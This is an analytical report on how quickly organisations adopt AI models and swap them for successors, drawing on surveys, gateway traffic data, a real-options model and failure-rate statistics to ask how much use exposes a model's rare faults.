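In August and September 2025, Deloitte surveyed people at director level or above in 24 countries who were directly involved in their company's AI work. It asked them to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments, such as pilots and test cases, had moved into production. A quarter said 40% or more, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months, which meant between November 2025 and March 2026. Deloitte took this as a sign that the path ahead was "clear and achievable", but the forecast is weak evidence for that because it came from the people in charge of the projects.

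Deloitte's forecast was probably too optimistic. The closest thing to a later check is Madrona's survey, which found that 83% of buyers had moved fewer than half of their pilots into production over the previous 12 months, and that more than a third had moved fewer than a quarter. Only 17% had moved half or more. For 54% of firms to have passed Deloitte's 40% mark, another 37% would have to have moved between 40% and 50% of their pilots. But fewer than 50% of Madrona's buyers had moved between a quarter and a half, so about three-quarters of that group would have to be above 40%.

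The comparison is rough. Madrona used a far smaller sample and asked about only one year, while Deloitte asked about all experiments to date. Pilots that began late in the year had little time to reach production, so the eventual conversion rate may be higher.

Digital Applied's survey found a similar pattern for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. According to State of AI, 78% of the executives surveyed had agent pilots, but 14% had agents at production scale. Of the organisations that had tried to expand beyond a pilot, 64% had stalled, and 72% of those stalls had lasted six months or more.

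Large companies may still have a lot of AI in use. In a separate Deloitte survey of 515 leaders at US companies with revenue above $500 million, conducted in November and December 2025, 44% reported 31 or more production-ready uses of AI. A company that had deployed 31 of its 100 experiments could count towards that 44% and still fall short of the 40% deployment mark in Deloitte's other survey.

Firms have recently been better at predicting whether they will use AI at all. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared the share of US firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that reported using it six months later. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and has lately been close to expectations. TechInformed gives some of the paper's figures. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more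 than 25%, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

These are national totals, so one firm's delay can cancel out another's early start. The threshold is also much lower, because a firm counts as soon as someone there uses AI for work, whereas Deloitte asked about whole systems in production.

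### What official statistics count

The US data come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Statistical offices in Europe ask a similar question once a year. Their latest figures are:

| Population | Share using AI | Earlier figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees | 24.6% (21 September to 4 October 2026) | 17.3% (November 2025) | Kent Applied, from Census data |
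| US businesses with at least 250 employees | 40.7% (average of six surveys to 4 October 2026) | About 30% (February 2026) | Willison, from Census data |
| German firms with at least 10 employees | 37% (2026) | 26% (2025) | Destatis |
| Finnish enterprises | 55% (spring 2026) | 38% (2025) | Statistics Finland |
| EU firms with at least 10 employees | 20% (2025) | 13.5% (2024) | Cyprus Mail, from Eurostat data |

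The first figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a consultancy that charts the Census results. The second comes from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), in which the software developer Simon Willison averaged the results by firm size. The German figure is from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and the Finnish figure is from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports Eurostat's EU-wide result for 2025.

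Other counts are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. Its data come from Ramp, a corporate card issuer whose customers are not a cross-section of American business. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

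Much of the disagreement comes from which businesses are counted and how. The US survey includes businesses with fewer than ten employees, which the German survey leaves out, and asks only about the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that the share was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

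The US question has also changed. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this phrase was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. The survey now asks about use in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the reported share was about 12% in September 2025 under the old wording and about 30% in February 2026 under the new one. At least part of that increase comes from the new question. The series may break again, because since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", following a presidential order on terminology.

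Because these surveys count any use of AI at work, they don't measure how long integrated systems take to adopt. Use can also be light. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The statistics do show that many firms are still adopting AI for the first time. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose by 11 percentage points in a year, which means that long adoption times affect far more than a few latecomers.

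### Slow and fast adopters

The longest time in these sources comes from government. In a policy brief on the capacity of the British state, AIPEX (2026) mentions procurement exercises that take 26 months from need to deployment. The brief gives this as an example of what goes wrong, so it shouldn't be treated as an average. But if a department did take that long, the median model released on the day the department identified its need would have disappeared more than a year before the system went live.

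Banks and hospitals have extra steps. State of AI estimates that a bank needs three to 12 months to validate a model, which means having specialists check it independently before the bank relies on it. For an American hospital, the agreement on handling patient data takes four to 12 weeks, and clinical validation can add six to 18 months. Sneider blames such requirements for low rates of production use, but those requirements alone cannot explain the ranking in Digital Applied's survey. Healthcare comes last, with 8% of organisations at production scale, but financial services come first, with 21%. Large banks may have more staff and money for the work.

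In healthcare, too, a general adoption figure is a poor measure of the use of integrated systems. Kent Applied's chart puts AI use among US health care and social assistance businesses at 27.6%, above the national average. That group includes small practices and care providers as well as hospitals, and a business counts as using AI even if it only drafts a letter with a chatbot.

Organisations can probably adopt coding tools faster than other AI systems. Buyers surveyed by Madrona rated code generation by far the most valuable use of AI in their technology departments. A programmer can try a coding tool alone, inside software the team already uses, and existing tests catch some of its mistakes. The tool may need access to the team's code but not to customer records or payroll.

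Madrona does not report a separate adoption time for coding tools, but the estimates above suggest how quickly a firm could adopt one. A firm that skipped the formal pilot and spent four weeks on a security questionnaire, then four on a data agreement and two on staff training, would go live after ten weeks, or 70 days. If an existing contract already covered the tool, the firm might not need the questionnaire or the data agreement either, which would save eight weeks.

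Using the median times to succession and withdrawal, and assuming that work starts on release day, the examples leave these windows of use:

| Adoption time | Example | Days of use before the successor | Days of use before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | Coding tool, no formal pilot | 17 | 319 |
| 6 months | Contract alone, in the slower half of Madrona's deals | 0 | 206 or fewer |
| 8 months | Gartner's prototype to production | 0 | 146 |
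| 18 months | Overrunning integration described by Deloitte | 0 | 0 |
| 26 months | British procurement described by AIPEX | 0 | 0 |

An organisation in the last two rows has to launch on a different model from the one it first chose, so its experience is not evidence about the original model.

### How rapid progress can delay commitment

Some delay may be deliberate, because a firm that expects much better AI soon has a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) sets out when waiting makes financial sense, using real-options theory, which places a value on being able to invest later.

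Tewari's model has two periods. In the first, a firm chooses to deploy a system, run a pilot or wait. By the second, AI has improved by an amount that nobody knew in advance, and a firm that piloted or waited can now decide whether to deploy. These are the variables, with the values from Tewari's main example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | How much the task is worth to the firm (Tewari writes A) | 1 |
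| m₀ | AI capability in the first period | 1 |
| M | AI capability in the second period, unknown in advance | varies |
| μ | The expected value of M | 1.8 |
| k₀ | The firm's own ability to use AI, including its data, skills and controls | 0.8 |
| I | The cost of full deployment, which the firm cannot recover | 2 |
| d | Ability gained by deploying in the first period | 0.2 |
| p | The cost of a pilot | 0.12 |
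| ℓ | Ability gained from a pilot | 0.4 |
| δ | The value today of 1 earned in the second period | 0.95 |
| ρ | The share of AI's improvement that a deployed system can absorb without paying I again | 0 to 1 |

A working system earns the task's value multiplied by the firm's ability and by the capability of the AI. The three choices are then worth:

Deploy = a·k₀·m₀ − I + δ·a·(k₀ + d)·[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

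Wait = δ·E[max(0, a·k₀·M − I)]

Pilot = δ·E[max(0, a·(k₀ + ℓ)·M − I)] − p

E is the expected value over all possible outcomes for M. The second and third formulas take a maximum because a firm that has not committed can walk away if AI improves too little. Greater uncertainty makes this freedom more valuable, so it raises the value of waiting and of piloting. It does not change the value of deploying, which depends only on the expected improvement.

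Let V be the larger of Pilot and Wait, and let D₀ be the value of deploying when ρ is zero. Deploying at once is the best choice if ρ is at least

ρ* = (V − D₀) / [δ·a·(k₀ + d)·(μ − m₀)]

If ρ* is above 1, no design is flexible enough to justify deploying immediately. If it is zero or below, even a completely rigid system is worth deploying.

In the example, a firm that deploys pays 2 and earns 0.8 in the first period. If its system absorbs none of the improvement, it earns 1 in the second, which is worth 0.95 today. D₀ is therefore 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 = −0.25. Tewari calculates that a pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting 0.014, so V is 0.117, and

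ρ* = (0.117 + 0.25) / (0.95 × 1 × 1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.48

The firm should deploy now if its system can absorb at least about 48% of the coming improvement, and run the pilot otherwise. Deploying a rigid system that absorbs 20% loses 0.098, while deploying a flexible one that absorbs 80% gains 0.358.

If the firm expects faster progress, with μ at 2.4, the pilot's value rises to 0.726 and ρ* rises to about 0.73. A system that absorbs 60% of the improvement was worth deploying at once in the first case, but here the firm does better to pilot and commit later. Faster progress can also have the opposite effect. At μ = 1.4, ρ* is about 0.66, so a move from slow to moderate progress makes immediate deployment easier to justify.

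Progress here means better or cheaper AI. Splitting the same annual improvement into more releases doesn't change μ, but buyers might still hesitate if they take each launch as a sign of faster progress.

Replaceable components raise ρ, because a firm that can change the model without rebuilding its data connections, permissions and tests keeps benefiting from an early deployment as AI improves. In the two-period version, this makes ρ* easier to reach but doesn't change it. Tewari also gives a version in which AI improves continuously and the firm chooses when to deploy. In that version, replaceable components lower the level of AI capability at which committing becomes worthwhile, because they increase the system's earnings from better AI and reduce the cost the firm cannot recover. With Tewari's illustrative numbers, this threshold is about 41% as high for a fully replaceable design as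 for a completely rigid one.

The model is theoretical, and Tewari chose its numbers for illustration. It leaves out the extra cost of making components replaceable, assumes the lessons of a pilot are known in advance, and includes competition only as a fixed cost of delay. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software.

The surveys partly support the theory. In Madrona's survey, 77% of enterprises re-evaluate their AI vendors at least every six months, which is consistent with wanting to keep their options open. But when a pilot stalls, the same buyers mainly blame integration, compliance and doubts about returns. Engineering and paperwork probably cause more of the delay than deliberate waiting does.

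Firms that pilot early and commit late will often test one model and launch on another. A small team may use the first model for only a few months, with clean data. A fault that appears only with real customers or messy records could then go unnoticed in that model, even if many firms tried it.

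## How quickly working applications move to a new model

When an organisation moves an AI system to a new model from the same supplier, the contract, the connections to company data and the staff training mostly stay in place. Some applications switch within days of a release, while others stay on an old model for a year or more. Published figures for how quickly applications switch differ widely, partly because they count different things.

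### The steps of a swap

Suppose an online shop has an application that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. To try a new model, an engineer first changes the model's name in the code. A developer can change one string of text and be testing another provider "in seconds", according to *AI Gateway is now generally available*, a product announcement from Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs an AI gateway.

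The engineers then rerun their tests, which are past emails with known right outcomes. Some checks are simple, such as whether the refund matches the receipt. Others, such as whether the reply is accurate and polite, need a person or another model to judge.

When tests fail, the engineers usually have to fix the prompts, the written instructions sent with each request. Prompts often contain corrections for the old model's tendencies. If the old model's replies were too long, the prompt may demand very short ones, and a new model that already writes briefly might then leave out the date of the refund. Tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to operate other software, can also break. If the shop's payment system accepts only order numbers without hyphens and the new model includes the hyphens, the refunds fail even though the model interpreted the emails correctly.

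*Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, a VentureBeat article (Marshall, 2026), describes how several companies handle switching models. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, said that engineers tailor their software to the first model and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". He expects the biggest differences in results to come from the harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls its tools. Box now tests models and harnesses in combination. Kus also warned that executives often assume a newer model will give better results and are often wrong.

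If the shop fine-tuned its old model, or trained it further on the shop's own examples, it has to repeat that work too. PayPal faced this with an agent that helps shoppers find and buy products. During internal testing, it moved the agent to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned that model, which improved accuracy but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, because the work takes a specialist team and has to be repeated for each new model.

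Next, the engineers compare the repaired version with the old one on quality, speed and cost. Tetrate, a start-up whose software can choose a model for each request, told Marshall that its customers first try this with one team and make it their default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

The shop can then release the new model gradually, for example by sending it 1% of emails, checking the refunds, and raising the share over several weeks. It should keep the old model's name, prompts and any fine-tuned version together so that it can switch back, because prompts repaired for the new model may work badly with the old one. The shop can't switch back after the developer retires the old model. If the developer gives 60 days' notice and the shop starts that day and needs 40 days for the swap, it has 20 days left to switch back.

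Gateways can automatically switch an application back to an earlier model, but only after some kinds of failure. Vercel's *What is an AI gateway* describes a list of fallback models, which the gateway tries in turn when the first choice fails. This helps when a provider has an outage or limits requests, but not when a model refunds the wrong customer, because the gateway still receives a normal response. Fallbacks can also hide which model answered, since the application receives only the final result.

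### Pinned versions and names that move

In this example the shop decides when to start, because it has pinned its model. If it used a name that always points to the newest model, such as OpenAI's chat-latest, OpenAI would change the model first and the shop would find out from live use what it needs to repair. That may be acceptable for a tool that suggests newsletter ideas, but if the tool handles refunds, customers would be the first to encounter any new fault.

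A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a specific snapshot. Maxim's *Vercel AI Gateway Models* lists both claude-3-5-sonnet and claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, at the same price. The second name identifies a snapshot, but a developer who uses the first has to look up which snapshot it stands for and whether that can change.

Pinning also makes faults easier to trace. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) warns that providers of closed models can change a model's behaviour through silent updates, which makes research hard to reproduce. It cites a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within three months. If an application records only a moving name, its records don't show which version produced a given answer.

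### Evidence that traffic moves within weeks

The best public evidence of fast movement is Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers seven months of traffic, up to April 2026, from more than 200,000 teams. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and developers charge for. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in mid-February, handled most of the Sonnet family's tokens by March, its first full month. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, accounted for nearly a quarter of the Opus family's tokens for the whole of April. It was available for only half the month, so its share after launch was probably closer to half. The older versions were still available, so these teams did not have to move.

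Teams tried Claude Fable 5 even sooner. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days of Fable 5's launch on 9 June, teams sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then suspended access to comply with a US export-control directive, and restored it after the controls ended on 30 June.

Those four days show how quickly teams will try a model, but not whether they would have kept using it. Fable was also a new line above Opus, not a replacement for Opus 4.8. First-day figures don't show whether teams keep using a model either. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reached more than twice as large a share of teams in its first 24 hours as any other recent launch. A team could count towards that figure by sending a few test requests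 and never using Jev again.

A new model's large share of its family's traffic doesn't prove that applications have moved to it, either. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached the gateway on 16 June but still accounted for 76% of the GLM family's tokens for the whole month. Vercel's previous fastest example of migration within a family, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took until its second month to reach a similar share. But GLM 5.2 would also have reached 76% if no applications had switched, the older GLM models had kept handling 24 units of traffic, and GLM 5.2 had attracted 76 units of new work. New work probably explains part of the real figure, because GLM 5.2's daily traffic grew about 50-fold in two weeks and its number of customers grew even faster.

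Traffic also moves between developers. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and the second-largest share, after Anthropic's, in July. Google's share of tokens for personal assistants fell by more than half in one month, and most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek.

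The most striking claim comes from a more recent TechRadar article on Vercel's data, *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026). It gives AI models a "half-life" of six weeks and reports that most AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. The headline does not define "half-life", and two definitions would lead to quite different conclusions.

It could mean that a model's traffic halves every six weeks. If traffic starts at its highest level and falls steadily at that rate, the share of a model's lifetime use that happens in its first t weeks is

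1 − 0.5^(t/6)

The median time to a successor, as given earlier, is 87 days. At that point t is about 12.4 and the result is 76%, so on this definition the model gets about three-quarters of all its use before its successor appears. That would be encouraging for anyone hoping to find faults early, although the small share of traffic that remains could include the most sensitive applications.

It could also mean that half of all traffic at any moment goes to models less than six weeks old. That could be true even if most existing applications never switched, as long as enough new work started on new models. The claim that most traffic runs on models under two months old would also be consistent with this reading.

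Vercel also has a commercial interest in the subject. In *The AI Gateway for developers*, it describes itself as a launch partner of the major AI developers and promises that new models will work "the minute they ship". Its customers chose a product designed for switching models, so they probably switch more readily than other firms. The biggest customers are especially well prepared to switch. Vercel found that teams sending at least ten million requests a month regularly used 35 different models on average, while those sending 1,000 to 10,000 used three. Consumer applications accounted for 63% of tokens in April and business applications for 30%, although by June business use was slightly ahead.

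Vercel's gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, but this is still a small part of the market. OpenAI's API alone handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, or roughly 267 trillion that month, according to *State of AI*, a study of the OpenRouter gateway by the venture capital firm a16z.

New models can be heavily used without being frontier models. Tunguz calculated in *Model Release Exhaustion* that 84% of tokens among OpenRouter's top models went to models that were not state of the art. The six models that handled most of those tokens delivered about 77% of the frontier's performance and cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5. Much of the rapid turnover may therefore involve cheap models that handle large volumes of simple work.

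Customer counts suggest that people do leave old models, but that some stay for months. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the share of customers a model retains by its fifth month ranges from high single digits to about 40%, compared with about 90% for ordinary software companies. At the median release interval, a five-month-old model has been superseded for about two months, so up to about 40% of its early customers may still be using it two months after its replacement came out.

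### Evidence that applications move slowly

VentureBeat's October 2026 survey asked specifically about applications already in use. Its respondents work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. According to Marshall, 47% said that within the previous year their employer had put a different model into a live AI system and left the rest of the application as it was. Only those respondents answered questions about the swap:

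| Answer | Share of those whose company had swapped a model |
|---|---|
| Almost no effort, close to a configuration change | 13% |
| A few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| More than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| The new model performed as well or better | 55% |
| Performance dropped and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

Vercel describes moving to a newer model in the same family as "a config change". Only about 6% of all respondents to VentureBeat's survey (13% of 47%) reported a swap like that in the previous year. About 21% reported a swap that led to rework or a return to the old model. The survey counts rework and returns together, so it doesn't show how many companies went back.

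The survey did not ask why companies changed models or whether the new one was cheaper. Some drops in performance may have followed a deliberate move to a smaller model to save money. The survey also measured engineering work, not the time between a model's release and its use in the application. A company that needed only a week of work could have waited five months to start.

The sample is probably small, too. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June round of the same series had 101 self-selected respondents to its survey on managing AI agents. If the October round was about the same size, around 47 people answered the questions about swaps. Sampling error alone would then give the 45% figure a range of about 31% to 59%. The finding that most swaps take weeks is more reliable, since the lower end of the range around its 70% would still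 be a majority. Self-selection could bias either figure.

Datadog sells software for monitoring applications, so it can see when its customers add a model and when they stop using one. *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from more than a thousand of these customers, found that they add new models quickly but retire old ones slowly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of organisations in its first month, but in March 2026, 19% still used Sonnet 4.5 and 22% still used GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also the most common model in the requests Datadog examined, almost two years after its release and more than a year after OpenAI released a successor.

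These shares overlap because more than 70% of the organisations used at least three models. A firm might adopt Sonnet 4.6 for a new chatbot within weeks of the model's release while leaving an older document-sorting tool on GPT-4o.

More recent data from large firms also include superseded models. Databricks, a data and AI company, publishes an index of traffic from thousands of enterprises that use its gateway. On 2 November 2026, the index still listed Claude Opus 4.8 separately, alongside Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, 101 days after Opus 4.8 was superseded. Databricks' own employees get new models much faster. The company describes a process for giving all 12,000 of them access on the first day, with experimental access, spending limits and evaluation. Employees can switch back to another model if an answer looks wrong, which is harder to arrange for an application that customers depend on.

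Teams sometimes keep an existing model deliberately. An executive at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, said at a VentureBeat event that he would be willing to switch from a larger model to a small one halfway through an open-source coding challenge, but that in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

### How long researchers use a model

Scientific use shifts to new models even more slowly. Trišović's study, published in April 2026, covers 62 language models and 108,514 papers that cite them. An AI classifier used the sentences around each citation to separate papers that only mentioned a model from those that used it to produce a result, for example by sorting documents or simulating people's answers. Using a model to polish the writing did not count. Trišović weighted the remaining 22,504 papers to represent the wider literature.

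For each model, the study defines two measures:

- Time to peak is the model's age when the largest number of papers use it.
- Lifespan is how long its use stays at or above half of that peak.

Suppose 10 papers use a model in its first year, then 60, 100, 70 and 30 in the next four years. Use peaks in the third year and is above half that level from the second year through the fourth. Because each model is compared with its own peak, a model with a few specialist users can have the same lifespan as one with thousands of users.

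Annual counts are noisy, so Trišović fitted a curve to each model's use, scaled so that its busiest year equals 1:

use = β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ²

Here τ is the model's age in years. If β₂ is negative, use rises and then falls, with a peak at τ = −β₁/(2β₂). Trişović could estimate a peak for 57 of the 62 models. The study's calculations of peaks and lifespans exclude models whose use was still rising.

Trišović also fitted one curve to all the models from each release year. The peaks came steadily earlier, and the curves became narrower. If a curve reaches 1 at its peak, use falls to half at a distance of √(1/(2|β₂|)) years on either side, so the time above half is √(2/|β₂|). The last column applies this formula to the published values of β₂:

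| Release year | Peak use, years after release | β₂ | Approximate years above half of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | −0.06 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | −0.08 | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 2.9 | −0.15 | 3.7 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | −0.26 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | −0.45 | 2.1 |

If a curve peaks below 1, the true figure in the last column is lower than shown. A separate analysis of the individual models found the same trend, with time to peak 27% shorter and lifespan 23% shorter for each later release year. Release year predicted both measures much better than a model's size, design or openness. Trišović thinks competition from newer models may explain the trend but says the data do not identify the cause.

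The figure for 2023 is the least certain. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 has only three annual counts, and a quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three points. A 2023 model that was going to peak after four years would still have been rising in 2025, and the study would have excluded it. Excluding such models may make the newest models look shorter-lived than they are. Trišović tested for this by requiring models to have been out longer, and the decline weakened only slightly. The trend is probably real, but the 1.5-year figure is only approximate.

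Papers also appear months after the research they describe, so actual use peaks earlier than publications do. The classifier missed about 42% of the sentences that described real use, although Trišović argues that this lowers the counts without moving the peak much. Scientists may stop citing a model once using it becomes routine, which would make its lifespan look too short.

Even with these errors, scientific use of a model probably peaks after its successor is released. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo followed less than eight months later. If GPT-4 followed the average for its year, its use in published research peaked about 18 months after release, around September 2024, when GPT-4o was also available. Recent models typically stay available for about 13 months, so a peak at 18 months would come after they were withdrawn. But the peak may now come sooner. If the time to peak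 kept falling by 27% a year, a 2025 model would peak after roughly 290 days, which is before a typical withdrawal but still more than six months after a typical successor's release.

This delay matters because published research is one way people outside the developer can document a model's faults. Scientists can archive an open-weight model and continue their work on it, but they can study a closed model only for as long as the developer keeps it available.

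### Why the fast and slow figures can all be right

The sources describe different groups and count different things:

| Source | Population | Unit counted | Time scale | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Software teams that use its gateway | Tokens or requests | Days to months | Sonnet 4.6 handled most Sonnet tokens by its first full month |
| Datadog | Companies that monitor their AI applications with its software | Organisations that use a model at all | Months | 17% used Sonnet 4.6 in its first month, while 19% still used Sonnet 4.5 |
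| Marshall | People who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees | Respondents whose company swapped a production model | The past 12 months | 47% had swapped; 70% of those needed weeks or more |
| Trišović | Scientific papers | Papers that used a model in their methods | Calendar years | Use of 2023 models peaked after about 1.5 years |

Measured adoption can differ greatly depending on whether traffic or applications are counted. In a hypothetical group of 100 applications, five process 1,000 units of traffic each and 95 process ten each. If only the five large ones switch, the new model handles 5,000 of the 5,950 units. Gateway data would show that 84% of traffic had moved, while a survey of applications would show that 5% of them had.

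In April 2026, 22% of requests on Vercel's gateway ended with the model calling a tool, but those requests accounted for 59% of tokens. A team that moved only its tool-using agents to a new model could appear to have moved most of its work if usage is measured in tokens.

How quickly an application moves to a new model also depends on who runs it. A software start-up with a gateway and automatic tests can change models in an afternoon, whereas a researcher may need to keep the same model throughout a study so that the results are consistent. For finding faults that appear only under varied use, the number of applications is probably more informative than the number of tokens, because a million similar requests from one coding agent may reveal less about a model than a thousand requests from each of many different businesses.

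### After the first purchase

A firm that took eight months to adopt its first AI system may therefore need only weeks to adopt the next model. The formula for the window of use still applies, with the time needed for a swap in place of the time needed for first adoption. Using the same medians as before, 87 days to a successor and 389 to withdrawal, and assuming that work starts on release day and proceeds without interruption:

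| Time to working use | Example | Days before the successor | Days before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Only the name changes | 86 | 388 |
| 3 weeks | A few weeks of engineering | 66 | 368 |
| 6 weeks | More than a month of engineering | 45 | 347 |
| 8 months | First adoption | 0 | 146 |

Most companies in VentureBeat's survey that swapped a model could therefore have used the new one for some time before its successor arrived, if they had started promptly. But changing to a different supplier can reopen the contract and the security review, and a bank that has to validate every new model independently would probably never finish before the successor arrived.

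Frequent swaps also take up a lot of engineering time. Suppose a firm spent eight months on its first adoption and launched on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 29 May 2026. Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June. If each swap took five weeks, the firm would have moved to Sonnet 5 on 4 August, 55 days before Sonnet 5.5 came out on 28 September, and to Sonnet 5.5 on 2 November. Its engineers would have spent 70 of the 157 days between the launch and the second move working on swaps.

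The firm could reasonably skip Sonnet 5 and go straight to Sonnet 5.5. It would then have used Sonnet 4.6 for all 157 days instead of 67, giving it more time to discover that model's faults.

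## How much use it takes to expose a failure

How much more that firm would learn from 157 days with Sonnet 4.6 than from 67 depends on how many tasks it gives the model each day and how rare the fault is. A common fault will probably show up in the first week, but a very rare one may take more tasks to expose than the firm will ever run.

### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Suppose a model fails in a certain way with probability p on each task, and that the outcome of one task has no effect on the next. The chance that a single task goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n tasks in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

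1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of failure on each task is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 1,000 tasks and reaches 95% after about 3,000. If the chance on each task is one in ten million, the chance of at least one failure is only 0.03% after 3,000 tasks, and reaching 95% takes about 30 million.

The chance of at least one failure differs from the expected number of failures, n × p, though people sometimes confuse the two. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats them as equal in a footnote about a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer. This model would average one harmful answer a day, but about 37% of days would have none.

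An organisation usually has the opposite problem. It has run n tasks without seeing a failure and wants to know how high p could still be. A cautious answer is the value of p at which a clean run would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

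If a model completes n tasks without a given kind of failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that failure is about 3/n, which drug-safety specialists call the rule of three. A firm that runs 100 tasks a day and sees no such failure can put the rate below about one in 2,200 after 67 days and below about one in 5,200 after 157 days. To get the bound down to one in ten million, it would have to run the same model for about 820 years without such a failure.

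Real tasks are not independent, which makes these bounds too optimistic. Some users phrase requests in ways that trigger a fault, and they may do so every day. The pilot of ChatEHR, a chat tool inside Stanford's electronic health records, had 150 users and 3,000 chat sessions, according to the university's Shah Lab. If all those sessions had run on one model without showing a particular failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 1,000. But if the failure depended entirely on how each person worked, the pilot would amount to only 150 trials, and as many as 2% of users could still be at risk. Heavy users make this worse. At one health system described by the trade magazine 24x7, 5% of users accounted for half of all AI conversations.

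### Exposure in each setting

If a model handles u(t) tasks on day t, its exposure is the sum of u(t) over the window of use. It makes sense to calculate exposure separately for each setting, because the same model may fail at different rates in different kinds of work. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar practice in drug safety, where the rule of three is applied separately to groups of patients by age and gender.

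By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, ChatGPT would handle about 218 billion messages in 87 days, the median time to a successor given earlier, though these would be split among several models.

Most consumer use of ChatGPT is unlike use in a bank or a hospital. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of consumer conversations and found that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming made up a relatively small share.

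Imagine a model that handles 22 billion tasks in its 87 days, divided as follows. The hospital figure is the size of the ChatEHR pilot, and the others are invented:

| Setting | Tasks in 87 days | Upper bound on the failure rate if no failure has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 20 billion | 1 in 6.7 billion |
| Coding | 2 billion | 1 in 670 million |
| Banks | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Hospitals | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

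If the developer pooled all four rows, it would get a bound of about one in 7 billion, which is far too low for hospitals. Suppose the model mixes up two patients' records once in every 10,000 hospital sessions and can't make a similar mistake elsewhere. After 22 billion tasks, there would still be a 74% chance that it had never made this mistake.

Some faults occur across settings. A model that invents references for students will probably invent them for doctors too, so consumer use can expose that fault for hospitals. Consumer use is much less likely to expose faults that depend on a hospital's own records, software or working routines.

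### Failures that take time to appear

Some harms become visible only long after the task that caused them. If an AI summary leaves out a patient's allergy, nobody may find out until a doctor next prescribes the drug. Let L be this delay, or latency. A failure with latency L cannot appear in a window shorter than L, however many people use the model. In a window of W days with r tasks a day, only the tasks from the first W − L days can reveal the failure before the window closes:

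r × max(0, W − L)

A bank might use a model to help assess 1,000 loan applications a day, where the first bad loans take at least 180 days to default. In an 87-day window, the bank would learn nothing about errors that led it to approve bad loans, even if it assessed a million applications a day. In a 389-day window, loans approved in the first 209 days, from 209,000 applications, would have time to default.

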